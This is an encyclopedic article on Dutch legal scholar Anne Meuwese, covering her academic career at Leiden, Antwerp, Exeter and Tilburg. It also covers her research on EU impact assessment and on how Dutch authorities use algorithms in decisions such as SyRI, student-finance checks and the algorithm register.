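# Anne Meuwese: career and work on EU impact assessment, algorithms in government and the AI Act

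## Education, university posts and advisory roles

Anne Meuwese is a Dutch legal scholar who has been professor of Public Law and Governance of Artificial Intelligence at Leiden University in the Netherlands since 1 November 2020. Public law, chiefly constitutional and administrative law, establishes government and binds it in its dealings with citizens. Most of her work concerns one of three subjects: how the European Union assesses its own draft laws, how Dutch authorities use algorithms and what citizens can find out about that use, and how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, works in practice.

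AI matters to public law because authorities make huge numbers of decisions about people and now use software in the process. If a municipality uses a risk score to choose which welfare recipients must come in for an extra check, it still needs a legal basis for the check and must treat like cases alike, and the people chosen should be able to learn enough to object. Lawyers developed those duties for officials working from case files. Much of Meuwese's recent work is about the harder question of how they apply when the step that mattered was a calculation several stages before the formal decision. AI may also help those who monitor government, since software can read far more official texts than any lawyer could. Meuwese raised both sides in *Anne Meuwese appointed Professor of Public Law & Governance of AI*, Leiden University's 2020 notice of the appointment. On this view, authorities find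 new technology harder to deal with than companies do because they have particular responsibilities towards citizens.

### Doctorate and postdoctoral years

Leiden's biographies of Meuwese start with her doctorate and do not record where or when she first studied law. She began publishing some years before the doctorate. The publication list on her staff page, Leiden University's *Anne Meuwese*, goes back to 2004, when she wrote a comment on "regulatory bodies" in Brussels that have no power to regulate, and reviewed a book about Australian competition policy. The review's title already contains the word *metaregulering*, or meta-regulation, meaning rules about how to make rules. In 2005 she published an article on the European Commission's impact assessments, the structured analyses that officials make of a problem, the options and the likely economic, social and environmental effects before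 they propose a law.

Leiden University awarded Meuwese a doctorate cum laude on 6 February 2008 for her thesis, *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking* (2008). Wim Voermans, of Leiden's department of constitutional and administrative law, supervised the thesis, and the Belgian constitutional lawyer Patricia Popelier co-supervised it. Meuwese concluded that impact assessment was becoming a normative force of its own in EU lawmaking.

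Leiden University has described Meuwese's research as looking beyond what a court can enforce. It takes a behavioural view of public law, in which constitutional and administrative law ultimately aim to influence how public bodies act. For example, when the law requires officials to give reasons, lawyers conventionally ask whether a decision letter contains reasons and whether they would survive in court. On the behavioural view, it also matters whether the duty makes officials think harder before they decide. If they paste in standard paragraphs, the rule has failed even if every letter complies.

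Legal texts and judgments alone cannot show what happens in practice, so research method matters for a lawyer like Meuwese. In 2008 she joined a debate on the subject in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal. The title of her reply was a question about whether legal researchers really want to be legal scientists. In her 2023 inaugural lecture at Leiden, *Alles wat je altijd al had willen weten over overheidsbesluitvorming* ("Everything you always wanted to know about government decision-making"), she asked similar questions, including whether authorities have changed how they decide since the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated large numbers of parents as fraudsters.

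After her doctorate, Meuwese held postdoctoral posts at the University of Antwerp and the University of Exeter. Leiden's biographies do not date them. In her July 2023 lecture, she said she had left the Leiden department fourteen years earlier, so around 2009. But the University of Antwerp's repository has an entry from October 2008 for the book edition of her thesis, *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking*, with an Antwerp address and under the law faculty's Government and Law research group. She may therefore have started at Antwerp before fully leaving Leiden, or she may have rounded the fourteen years. Either way, both posts fit between early 2008 and 2010.

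European Sources Online's bibliographic listing, *Meuwese, Anne C. M*, includes two articles from about this time that she wrote with the political scientist Claudio Radaelli. One, on better regulation in Europe, appeared in *Public Administration* in September 2009. The other, on impact assessment as a way of governing through procedure, appeared in *West European Politics* in January 2010. Neither publication is a law journal, and Leiden had this sort of record in mind when it later looked for a professor who could work in both law and public administration.

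### Tilburg or Leiden, 2010 to 2020

Leiden University has published two conflicting accounts of where Meuwese worked over the next ten years. According to the appointment notice and the version of the staff page that includes her publication list, she worked at Tilburg University from 2010 and became professor of European and Comparative Public Law there in 2013. The current staff page, also titled *Anne Meuwese*, gives the same dates and chair but places both posts in Leiden.

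Tilburg is the correct location. Tilburg University's research portal includes Meuwese's *Impact assessment in the European Union* (2012), a book chapter from the period in question. In her inaugural lecture, Meuwese spoke of having left Leiden and come back, and thanked the administrative lawyer Johan Wolswinkel for a collaboration that had started in Tilburg. Leiden University's list of publications from her time there offers weaker evidence. Its only entry between 2010 and 2018 is a 2015 chapter on court fees, written with Tom Barkhuysen, which would be unusually little for a full professor. Someone probably typed the wrong city when rewriting the biography. Of the university's three accounts, only this rewritten one gives a rank for the 2010 post, associate professor, which is plausible for someone who got a chair three years later.

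An undated author's note on a bookseller's website, Bookswagon's *Anne Meuwese*, describes her as a Tilburg professor and co-chair of the Standing Group on Regulatory Governance of the European Consortium for Political Research, an association of political scientists. The co-chair role suggests that regulation remained one of her main interests at Tilburg. The website is weak evidence that she held the role, but the role is consistent with her articles with Radaelli.

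Meuwese turned to digital government before she moved to Leiden. When she was appointed there, she was already taking part in a project on citizen-friendly data communication by public authorities, which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded under its programme for responsible innovation. In 2020 she also published a note on the Dutch judgment about SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud. The note's title refers to regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at a time.

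### SAILS and the Leiden chair

Meuwese returned for a chair that is part of SAILS (Society, Artificial Intelligence and Life Sciences). Leiden University's *SAILS* describes it as a network of AI researchers from all seven faculties, including archaeology, the humanities and the medical centre. Another university page, also titled *SAILS*, mentions aims in medical imaging, the search for candidate drugs, and algorithms that help with decisions in public administration, the judiciary and companies.

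Leiden did not gather all these people in a new AI faculty. It put them into the disciplines that already existed, and paid for the posts from university funds. A call from August 2019, Leiden University's *Full Professors* (2019), shows the plan at work. It advertised six chairs at once:

- Humanities and AI
- Public Law and Governance of AI
- Artificial Intelligence and Data Theory
- Artificial Intelligence in Medicinal Chemistry
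- Deep Learning Foundations
- Imaging and Visualisation

Colleagues in the home discipline, such as law or chemistry, expect a professor in such a chair to produce recognisable scholarship in that field, and those in the network expect the professor to be able to talk about AI.

Leiden University took two attempts to fill the public law chair. The first deadline was 15 September 2019, and the university advertised the post again in February 2020 in *Full Professor in Public Law and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In the second vacancy, it argued that public institutions govern differently now that so much of society is recorded as data. It said AI puts pressure on long-standing legal norms and on the concepts used in public administration, but could also do a good deal to improve compliance with public norms. The professor was to lead the debate on both the pressure and the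 potential benefits, teach in Dutch and English, supervise doctoral candidates, help coordinate SAILS and raise external funding. Leiden offered an initial four-year contract, followed by a permanent one if performance and funding allowed.

The job was formally split equally between the Faculty of Law and the Faculty of Governance and Global Affairs, which houses the public administration institute in The Hague. The appointment notice doesn't mention this split. It places Meuwese in the law school's Department of Constitutional and Administrative Law, with the task of "establishing links with public administration". Her research was to focus on how public authorities use AI and how law and governance respond.

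The vacancy also asked for "profound knowledge of AI applications within the public sector". In the acknowledgements of her inaugural lecture, Meuwese admitted that in the early days of what she called a challenging chair, she had looked up blogs with titles like "everything you always wanted to know about AI but were afraid to ask". The lecture's own title plays on the same phrase. She soon found that she could ask her colleagues in SAILS anything, and she credited Joost Batenburg's leadership for this. Most of her questions about natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) went to Matthijs Westera, who had agreed to work with a group of lawyers on WetSuite, a project that helps legal researchers analyse texts by computer. Westera also warned her against promising too much from AI, and she said she took this to heart.

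Meuwese's account in her inaugural lecture is specific about who taught her what, although speakers rarely criticise their employer on such ceremonial occasions. It describes the arrangement that SAILS was meant to produce, in which a lawyer with a public law problem can consult a computational linguist. Meuwese said she warmly applauded the decision to spread AI research over many fields. She added that, as a result, someone who attends a lecture to learn about government decision-making may find that it is mostly about AI.

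Meuwese said she had left the department because she was restless to go abroad and felt strongly that she had to choose her own path. She had not planned to come back, but now that she had, it felt as if it had been meant to happen. Her work still involved plenty of foreign travel, she said, and she hoped to feel a little less restless. She named two colleagues in the department who had shaped her as a scholar, Ymre Schuurmans and her former supervisor, Wim Voermans. The three had published together in 2009 on a possible administrative procedure act for the EU.

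### Editorial, advisory and management roles

Meuwese was on the editorial team of *RegelMaat*, a Dutch quarterly on lawmaking, at the time of her 2020 appointment and still was in November 2026. She had written for the journal earlier, starting with the 2004 book review, and the Leiden list includes sixteen of her contributions to it. Several of the later ones are about AI and lawmaking. In 2023 she asked in "WetGPT?" (*wet* is Dutch for a statute) whether a large language model can write laws. In 2025 she and M.A. Staal used an automated search to look for a new type of parliamentary amendment.

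On its current staff page, Leiden University also lists "Lid Raad van Advies" (member of an advisory board) among her present positions, but it does not name the organisation. The phrase is too common in Dutch to identify it.

In 2020 Meuwese also sat on the Regieraad Responsieve Overheid at the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations. Leiden translates *regieraad* as "Regulatory Council", but "steering council" is closer. "Responsive government" is a Dutch policy phrase for an administration that adapts to citizens. The staff page no longer lists this seat, so it is probably a past role. In 2023 the ministry published a report by R. Goené and Meuwese on what helps and hinders agencies that attempt "proactive customisation", which means fitting their service to a person's situation.

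She has written for other public institutions too. A 2008 policy paper summarised research for the European Commission on how to improve impact assessment. In 2022 the European Parliament's research service published her study of digitalisation and administrative law as an annex to a larger report. In 2023 she and seven co-authors evaluated the Dutch benefits system for the research bureau SEO.

Meuwese became Head of Department for Constitutional and Administrative Law at Leiden University on 1 January 2024. The university's announcement, *New Programme Director for master's programmes in Law* (2024), has caused some confusion over her role because its headline appears in the news list on her staff page. The new programme director was Marije Schneider, who took over from Armin Cuyvers. The announcement lists Meuwese among five new heads of department. Her current staff page does not mention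 the headship, which may mean that it has ended or that nobody added it.

Meuwese also leads the research project WetSuite. Since 1 January 2026, she and Francien Dechesne have led AIAction, a study of how different groups interpret the AI Act while there are no court rulings on it. She also contributes to the Mobility DesAIgn Lab, another NWO-funded project. A Dutch-language book on generative AI in government and the law, *Generatieve AI bij de overheid en het recht*, is due in early 2027.

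## Research on impact assessment in EU lawmaking

As a rule, only the European Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, can amend or reject the proposal, but by then Commission officials have already decided what the problem is and which solutions to consider seriously. Impact assessment is a check on those early choices. The Commission introduced it in 2002 on the recommendation of the Mandelkern group, an advisory body, as part of Better Regulation, its programme for improving how it prepares and reviews laws. In her 2008 thesis, Meuwese studied what happened to impact assessment once politicians and lobbyists began to use it, and whether it was starting to bind them.

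### How the Commission assesses a proposal

The directorate-general in charge of the proposal, roughly the Commission's equivalent of a ministry, carries out the impact assessment. Its officials first define the problem and ask whether the EU needs to act. They set objectives, develop the main options and estimate the economic, social and environmental effects of each. Then they compare the options and outline how the EU could monitor and evaluate the law. They should consult interested parties along the way, which means starting early. For a proposal on the sizes in which shops may sell packaged goods, the Commission identified five options, including fixing sizes nationally and fixing them for the whole EU, according to the European Parliament's *Nominal quantities for prepacked products*.

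The Commission publishes the finished report with the proposal, and the report accompanies it through the rest of the legislative process. Officials do not have to recommend the option with the greatest net benefit. Cost-benefit analysis is only one part of the assessment, which the Commission described as "an aid to decision-making, not a substitute for political judgement".

The Commission's official reason for introducing impact assessment was a lack of evidence in EU lawmaking. In *Hard questions, hard solutions*, Meuwese and Radaelli (2010) explained it as a political compromise. National governments, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and business groups all wanted more control over the Commission, which guarded its right to propose laws. Impact assessment was a procedure all sides could accept when none could get a treaty change or an outside watchdog through. Meuwese and Radaelli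 called this "the agreement to postpone disagreement".

They expected the old quarrel to resume over the assessments. Lobbyists might fight over the procedure too, or officials might reduce it to ticking boxes. But their interviews in Brussels also showed that directorates-general had hired analysts, and that officials who used to work separately now had to examine each other's plans. These changes suggest a more capable Commission, though they don't show that the laws improved.

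### Five uses of an assessment

Much of the quarrel was about what an assessment is for. Meuwese (2010), in *Two cases of impact assessment in environmental lawmaking*, set out five possible uses, which she had developed for the thesis:

- Speaking truth to power: analysts find the right solution, and politicians ought to adopt it.
- Giving reasons: the Commission explains why it chose this proposal. It already does so in an explanatory memorandum, and the explanation goes out of date once Parliament and the Council change the text.
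- Providing a forum for stakeholders: companies, campaign groups and others get a place to put their information and their interests on the table.
- Structuring the debate: strict procedural rules make participants deal with each other's arguments on the merits, so that tactics count for less.
- Highlighting trade-offs: the report shows what each option would gain and cost, and politicians choose.

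These are ideal types, and people can use one report in several ways at once. If the Commission reads its own report and then picks a different option from the one the report supports, an MEP who expects the truth will be annoyed, while a commissioner who expects a list of trade-offs will see nothing wrong.

### REACH: too many assessments

The REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation and Authorisation of Chemicals) replaced a system that almost everyone thought unfair. Chemicals on the market before 1981 faced much lighter rules than newer ones, so nobody knew enough about their dangers, and companies with newer products were at a disadvantage. REACH required industry to register some 30,000 substances that it made or imported in quantities of at least one tonne a year, and to supply information on their properties. Campaign groups accepted lighter information requirements for small quantities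 in return for compulsory testing of the old chemicals.

The Commission published its official assessment in October 2003, after five years of debate. It listed seven objectives:

- protecting health and the environment
- keeping the EU chemicals industry competitive
- preventing fragmentation of the internal market
- making the rules more transparent
- fitting in with international efforts
- discouraging animal testing
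- complying with world trade rules

The economist Jacques Pelkmans suggested that this was too many to handle. REACH also combined several instruments with different aims, and Meuwese asked whether each should have had its own assessment.

Timing was another problem. The Commission had made some of the fundamental choices in an earlier White Paper, when the available assessments were too sketchy to test them properly. By 2003 the analysis was precise, but there was little room left to change the design.

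Meuwese's sharpest criticism concerns how the Commission dismissed lighter rules, such as self-regulation by industry. The Commission said that chemicals needed full harmonisation, meaning one set of binding rules across the EU, to preserve the internal market, avoid trade distortions and guarantee a high level of protection. Those were the objectives, so the Commission should have asked how far self-regulation would achieve each one, even if self-regulation might have failed on all three. Instead, it treated the objectives as proof that only its own solution would do, which Meuwese called a circular argument and a common pitfall. On proportionality, the Commission offered little beyond an assurance that it had taken "great care" to avoid excessive costs.

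Estimates of the costs of REACH varied hugely, although most major studies put the direct cost at a few billion euros. A Green MEP accused two industry associations, Cefic in Europe and the ACC in the United States, of quoting €7 billion for testing when an assessment from May 2002 had given a range of €1.4 to €7 billion and a best estimate of €3.6 billion. The Commission roughly calculated that the long-term health benefits would be worth around €50 billion over 30 years, but said it did not intend this as an estimate. The environmental benefits were even harder to quantify. This gave opponents of REACH an advantage, since they could cite detailed studies of its costs while its supporters had only a rough calculation of its benefits.

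Industry then obtained more studies. In March 2004 the Commission's environment and enterprise departments signed a memorandum with Cefic and the employers' federation UNICE on further work on the effects on business. The accounting firm KPMG was to use case studies to examine, among other things, industry's prediction that companies would withdraw large numbers of chemicals from the market. A Commission research institute was to study the new member states. Trade unions and environmental groups joined the working group that supervised both studies, in the hope of reaching a common understanding of the impacts, but the disagreement grew. The environmental groups complained that the method left out benefits to business and exaggerated the costs of testing, and that they had no access to key parts of the work. Positions hardened further after KPMG's study came out.

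By October 2004, when the Dutch government held a workshop on REACH, 36 assessments were in circulation. The workshop settled on the pragmatic question of how to get the same regulation at lower cost. This is cost-effectiveness analysis, which doesn't consider whether a different regulation would bring greater benefits. In Parliament, three committees shared the lead and five more examined the file. MEPs despaired of having almost as many assessments as position papers. Environment commissioner Stavros Dimas told them that the original assessment showed benefits well above costs, while fellow commissioner Günter Verheugen publicly called the Commission's own proposal too complicated and too ambitious. In the Council, the studies were used more for bargaining than for deliberation, and officials said that past a certain point they no longer played any role.

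Meuwese classed the REACH impact assessment mainly as a forum for stakeholders. The process refuted the most extreme cost figures and won the support of some large companies. But industry could afford far more studies than the campaign groups could, which discredited the exercise in the groups' eyes. In *Embedding consultation procedures*, Meuwese (2011) pointed out that an impact assessment has no formal legal status, so anyone can write a report and call it one. The people she interviewed gave the Commission's assessments more authority but did not see them as a different kind of document.

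### CAFE: one good assessment

The Commission's 2005 strategy on air pollution, known as CAFE, had none of these difficulties. Scientists had studied the subject for years, and industry, campaign groups and national experts discussed the models and assumptions as well as the results. Most of them accepted the single long report that resulted.

In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that its chosen option would cost around €7.1 billion a year and bring benefits of €42 billion a year, including the prevention of 62,000 premature deaths. A more ambitious option in the same assessment would have prevented 74,000, and its benefits also far exceeded its costs. Parliament asked why the Commission had not proposed that option, but Dorette Corbey, the MEP in charge of the file, never got an explicit answer.

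Verheugen argued inside the Commission that costs rose steeply beyond a certain level of ambition while benefits grew only slightly, so the last step was not worth what business would pay for it. He was right to compare the extra cost with the extra benefit, because a large overall net benefit at the higher level of protection doesn't show that it is better than the lower one. But the Commission never published this as its criterion, and the more ambitious option also lacked political support. Meuwese thought that stating a criterion explicitly in the report could have avoided at least part of the controversy. Even so, readers of the report could see that the Commission had chosen its second option. CAFE came closest to the fifth use, highlighting trade-offs.

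Meuwese warned against treating either case as typical, as both were exceptional and came early in the system's life.

### Pack sizes and the first parliamentary assessment

The thesis had two more cases, the directives on pre-packaging and data retention. In the first, the Commission wanted to abolish most compulsory pack sizes. The European Parliament's *Nominal quantities for prepacked products* (2005) records that a parliamentary committee, led on this file by the French MEP Jacques Toubon, wanted to keep them for staples such as milk, butter, pasta and rice. Parliament commissioned its first impact assessment, which contradicted the Commission's, especially on the effects on vulnerable consumers.

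Much of the dispute was about consultation. Only six consumer organisations from the 25 member states had replied to the Commission, which concluded that pack sizes were not a major concern for consumer organisations. MEPs suspected that the others lacked the staff to answer. Meuwese noted that Parliament knew about the low response only because the Commission had to report it in its impact assessment.

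In a debate in February 2006, the Commission rejected the amendments but welcomed the fact that MEPs had assessed them (European Parliament, 2006). MEPs gave way at second reading, and fixed sizes survived only for wines and spirits, the trade publication Just Food reported.

### Soft constitutional law and meta-regulation

Meuwese reached the thesis's conclusion, that impact assessment was becoming a "self-standing normative force", by contrasting two ways of seeing the same rules.

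Impact assessment can be seen as meta-regulation, or rules about making rules. On this view, it is a matter of good management. The Commission requires its officials to analyse options for much the same reason that a company requires its engineers to test a design, and the assessment succeeds if it improves the regulation.

Soft constitutional law consists of norms that no court enforces but that shape legislation as constitutional rules do. Constitutions determine who may propose a law, who has a right to be heard and what reasons the legislator must give, and impact assessment touches on all three. For example, when MEPs want to amend a proposal, the Commission may object that nobody has assessed the amendment. This is a sensible request for analysis if impact assessment is treated as meta-regulation, but if it is treated as constitutional law, the Commission is trying to put a condition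 on the power of an elected parliament, which raises the question of where it got the authority to do so.

*Better Regulation as Soft Law* (2022) describes the EU's better regulation programme as exclusively soft law, because it falls outside the treaties and the EU has always run it through communications, guidance and reports.

After her doctorate, Meuwese pursued the question further in METARULES, a research project at Antwerp. The project description on researchportal.be contrasts the meta-rule that nobody may propose a bill without an impact assessment with the democratic assumption that a sovereign parliament can initiate laws. According to the project's final report, CORDIS's *Meta-rules and constitutional law*, many people who work with such rules overestimate how mandatory they are and underestimate how open they are to legal challenge. This helps explain how a rule without legal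 force can still have an effect, since officials who believe they must comply usually do. The project also found that lawmakers avoided full cost-benefit analysis and preferred tests that counted only costs, much as they had with REACH.

### Who reviews the assessments

If a norm has real force, someone should notice when officials comply with it badly. In *Regulatory Review of European Commission Impact Assessments*, Meuwese (2017), by then a professor at Tilburg, asked who does this for the Commission's impact assessments. She found four reviewers, which did not all review the same thing.

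| Reviewer | What it reviews | Procedure or substance |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Scrutiny Board | The Commission's draft assessment | Mainly procedure |
| European Court of Auditors | The assessment, or the system as a whole | Substance, but limited so far |
| European Ombudsman | The assessment, usually after a complaint | Procedure |
| Court of Justice | The law itself, with the assessment as evidence | Procedure, with consequences for substance |

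The Regulatory Scrutiny Board is the only one that does this routinely. It sits inside the Commission and succeeded the Impact Assessment Board, which was made up of senior Commission officials. The new board also has three outside experts. It has no legal veto, but the commissioners have promised not to go ahead with a proposal without its positive opinion. Meuwese and S. Gomtsian examined the old board's opinions from 2010 and 2011 on subsidiarity (whether the EU should act at all) and proportionality (whether it goes further than necessary). More than 75% of the comments on subsidiarity and about 97% of those on proportionality were procedural. The board typically told officials to explain the need for their preferred option better, and seldom disputed the need itself. Meuwese thought outside experts might bring more attention to substance, but early signs suggested that the new board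 still focused on procedure.

The Court of Auditors reviewed the whole system in a 2010 report, drawing on more than 100 assessments and about 190 interviews. It found that officials often treated alternatives superficially because the Commission had decided to go ahead before the assessment began.

The Ombudsman has reviewed impact assessments less strictly than one might expect. In 2013 the Commission proposed a telecoms law, best known for phasing out roaming charges, after its board had twice rejected the assessment. A group of telecoms companies complained that the Commission had ignored the board's remaining criticisms. The Ombudsman found no maladministration because the final report explained how officials had dealt with the board's comments. Meuwese called this surprisingly formalistic, and it leaves complainants with a heavy burden of proof. In a case about a trade agreement with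 Vietnam, the Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had not assessed the effects on human rights. The Commission still refused to carry out that assessment, and the Ombudsman could only close the case with a critical remark.

Meuwese and her former co-supervisor, Popelier, introduced a 2011 journal issue on the legal implications of Better Regulation. In her own contribution, Meuwese called proportionality the main route to enforcement by judges. Nobody can ask the Court of Justice to annul an assessment, but someone who challenges a law as disproportionate can use the assessment as evidence. In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the Court held that the institutions must be able to show that they actually exercised their discretion and took all the relevant factors into account. An assessment is an obvious but imperfect way to show this, because Parliament and the Council may have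 rewritten the proposal since, leaving the judges with an analysis of a different law. Meuwese found little case law and thought it unclear how much weight the Court would give to impact assessment as such.

She also distinguished three views of what assessments are for. They should curb regulation on the deregulatory view, make decisions more rational on the technocratic view, and open up lawmaking on the participatory view so that powerful interests cannot capture it. None of the four reviewers took the deregulatory view, although critics often call Better Regulation deregulation under another name. Meuwese judged the technocratic view dominant. This fits the Court better than the board, whose approach she considered too procedural to be purely technocratic.

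### How strong is the norm?

The norm of assessing impacts seems to bind mostly the Commission. By the Commission's own count, it published more than 700 impact assessments from 2007 to 2014, while Parliament carried out about 20 and the Council none, although both had committed to assessing their substantial amendments. A draft agreement between the institutions provided for a joint panel to check the quality of such assessments, but the final version omitted the panel.

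The quality of the assessments is another problem, and the 2017 article reports plenty of evidence of it. Stijn Smismans and Rachel Minto checked 35 Commission assessments from 2011 to 2014 for six concerns that all EU policy is supposed to consider: fundamental rights, gender, social policy, discrimination, the environment and consumers. Only three mentioned all six. Some of the gaps may be harmless, since not every law has much to do with gender, but many assessments left out several of the six. Manuel Souto-Otero found that some assessments in education and culture analysed the effects of the preferred option but listed only the drawbacks of the others.

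These findings weaken the thesis's conclusion but do not refute it. Officials had come to accept that a major proposal needs an assessment, and that norm has some force. But they were much less bound by the idea behind it, that they should compare real alternatives before making up their minds.

More recent figures show some progress. Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025), in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, reviewed 143 assessments from December 2019 to November 2024 for Parliament's research service. The average score was 3.5 out of 5. Two thirds offered realistic alternatives, up from about half in the previous term. But the Commission quantified costs in 42% of them and benefits in only 26%, and many final reports only partly addressed the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's comments. Since 2021 the Commission has had a "one in, one out" policy of offsetting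 new administrative burdens, which gives officials another reason to count costs first. *Assessing the quality of European impact assessments*, a 2024 article, describes continuing confusion over what a good assessment is, so the scores should be treated with some caution.

The EU is also reconsidering data retention, the thesis's fourth case. In 2014 the Court of Justice invalidated the original directive, which required telecoms and internet providers to store data about their customers' communications. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Tech companies to see impact assessment on data retention, EU official says* that a Commission official had announced a new impact assessment in March 2025. It would examine overlaps between national laws and the possible need for EU rules. By June the Commission was collecting evidence, and EFF responded with its *Submission to the European Commission’s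 Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025).

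## Algorithms in Dutch government and what citizens can know

The European Commission publishes its impact assessments, so anyone can read them and object. When a Dutch authority decides about someone's benefit, it normally sends the decision only to that person, so outsiders can't see how it treats everyone else. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration reclaimed entire allowances over small discrepancies, and its automated selection sent applications from people without Dutch nationality for checks on a large scale. In *De A is van algoritme* ("The A is for algorithm"), al Khatib, Lokin and colleagues (2024), including Meuwese, wrote that this took so long to come out partly because judges considered each parent's repayment separately and nobody had a view of what the system was doing as a whole.

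A court did look at a whole system in the SyRI (System Risk Indication) case. SyRI linked data from the tax authority, benefits agencies and other bodies to flag possible fraud. On 5 February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to respect for private life. The state had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not check the state's account of how it worked. The organisations that won the case did not see the models either, because the court declined to order their disclosure, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*.

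In *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time* (2020), Meuwese called the judgment a wake-up call for the Dutch legislature. Neither chamber of parliament had debated the substance of the SyRI legislation, despite warnings from the Council of State, which advises on bills. But she thought the publicity had made SyRI seem more important than it was. Only a handful of municipalities used it, and no new requests had come in for a while, which made the government's decision not to appeal "slightly less heroic". The court had explained why SyRI fell short but not what a lawful system would look like, and she expected more litigation on the subject.

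### The argument of the inaugural lecture

Meuwese opened her inaugural lecture of 7 July 2023 with the example of people who had put up cameras around the Tata Steel works to record its emissions, because they did not trust the government to enforce the limits. She pointed out that cameras at the tax office would be no use, because an authority's output is millions of individual decisions (*beschikkingen*), binding rulings on particular cases that are sent to separate mailboxes.

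To contest such a decision, people need to know which moments and factors settled it, and often even a professional can't tell. Two weeks before the lecture, a group campaigning for better administrative law had given the interior minister a charter that promised citizens all the information that was important to them about a decision. Meuwese asked who decides what is important. Citizens can't ask for something they don't know exists. Sending them everything would overwhelm them and expose other people's data, and many authorities don't have a clear overview of the information they hold.

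Data tools make matters worse, even when they only support an official who takes the final decision. Meuwese gave the example of a risk system that treats people with purple trailers differently. This creates a rule about trailers that appears in no law, which she called a shadow rule (*schaduwregel*). Such rules are mostly about procedure. They may leave everyone's entitlement unchanged, but if two neighbours make the same mistake on a form, the one with the trailer is more likely to get caught. The trailer may also stand in for a more sensitive characteristic. In some systems, the characteristics that determine the score keep changing and are hard to extract. Officials also often let the score influence them too much.

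As a result, the path to a decision gets longer. The decisive code or data may come long before the formal decision, but many of the legal safeguards apply only to that decision.

Authorities have tried to do better since the scandals, but Meuwese argued that their corrections need still more data. To find older people who are missing out on an income supplement, the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions, has to analyse data about people who never asked for its help. Other authorities now use their algorithms to check whether applicants are entitled to a benefit before paying it. That is kinder than paying first and accusing people of fraud later, but it makes service harder to distinguish from enforcement. Some farmers didn't fill in an online questionnaire about whether they qualified for a government scheme for heavy polluters, because they feared that the government would later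 use their answers against them. Meuwese called this "information fear", which can arise even when the authority does nothing improper with the data.

The government's main answer to demands for openness was the algorithm register, a public website that lists algorithms used by authorities. Meuwese said that people could find only algorithms they already knew existed and could name exactly, and often not even those. A benefit recipient who wonders why the municipality has called her in will not know the name of the model. The register had already drawn criticism in June 2023, when the broadcaster NOS ran a story with a headline calling it a sham.

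### What the lecture proposed

Researchers face much the same problem as citizens. Most computer analysis of Dutch legal texts uses court judgments, because these are available, but judges see only a fraction of the decisions authorities make. Authorities do not have to publish decisions on matters such as social security. Meuwese thought this blanket exception was a little too easy, given the technical means of protecting personal data.

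One solution is synthetic data. A computer generates artificial decisions that resemble the real ones in relevant respects but can't be traced to anyone. Meuwese admitted that this costs money and energy, and said that pilots should show whether it is worth it. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, already offered researchers synthetic data about people in education, though not about its own decisions. Synthetic data preserve only the patterns that their makers reproduce, so they are less suitable for discovering unequal treatment that nobody has thought of.

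The other solution is to ask citizens to upload the decisions they have received, with guarantees for privacy and security. Real documents avoid the problem with synthetic data, but volunteers are not a random sample, so researchers could find a suspicious pattern without knowing how common it was.

To help citizens, Meuwese wanted authorities first to use the same techniques to check their own decisions for bias, whether made by hand or with software. Authorities could also work out when people successfully invoke a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when it would be too harsh, and share what they find with the public. The register should have a decent search function and include regular reports on how each algorithm performs.

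In Meuwese's ideal, each citizen would have a secure personal page showing what happens to their data, with links to the register, so they could see which factors might be decisive before any formal decision. She conceded that this would take an enormous investment and might again produce too much information, and suggested that carefully developed AI could help people interpret it. They would then rely on one system to explain another, and anyone who already suffers from information fear might never log in. To address that fear, she argued that authorities must show they take giving people relevant knowledge seriously, for example by reporting honestly on their own use of algorithms.

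She also announced a pilot, which depended on her finding funding. Students would upload their documents from DUO, and the researchers would report back to them. She wanted to collect data and to learn whether people who don't trust the government with their information would trust scientists. It is unclear whether the pilot went ahead. No title in Leiden University's list of her publications, which runs into 2026, suggests results from it.

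### The student-finance affair

DUO was a topical choice because it was in the news that summer over an algorithm that helped decide which students to check for fraud. Students who live away from home get a larger grant, and DUO selected some of them for checks partly based on staff experience. Al Khatib and colleagues described one rule that picked out students whose registered address was farther from their college than from their parents' home. The rule has some logic, since people often move out to be closer to their studies, but students may have other reasons to live near their family. Those students faced more scrutiny, although the law on student finance contained nothing about distance.

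If a student was selected, inspectors sometimes visited the student's address or the parents' home, and DUO could request travel records from the company that runs the public transport card. In March 2024 the newspaper *NRC* reported that an investigation had found indirect discrimination in the checks.

DUO then allowed outsiders to examine its algorithm, which is close to what Meuwese had asked of authorities. For *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues worked with the agency to test a method for detecting bias without data on ethnicity or other protected characteristics. Auditors often need such a method because privacy law may prevent them from obtaining those data. This also complicates the lecture's proposal, since an authority that is not allowed to record people's origins can't simply count how often it checks each group.

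According to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data* (2024), the affair also became part of a wider review in which all ministries and executive agencies had to investigate their use of personal data such as birthplace and nationality, and DUO had to re-examine its processing.

### Algoprudence

Better information helps citizens only if there is a standard to judge it by. In *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* ("How 'algoprudence' can contribute to a responsible use of machine-learning algorithms"), Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) argued that the existing standards were too vague. They looked at three general principles of Dutch administrative law, which require an authority to give reasons, prepare its decisions carefully and treat people without bias. These principles also cover conduct before a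 formal decision, including risk profiling, but they don't specify which model or characteristics a municipality may use.

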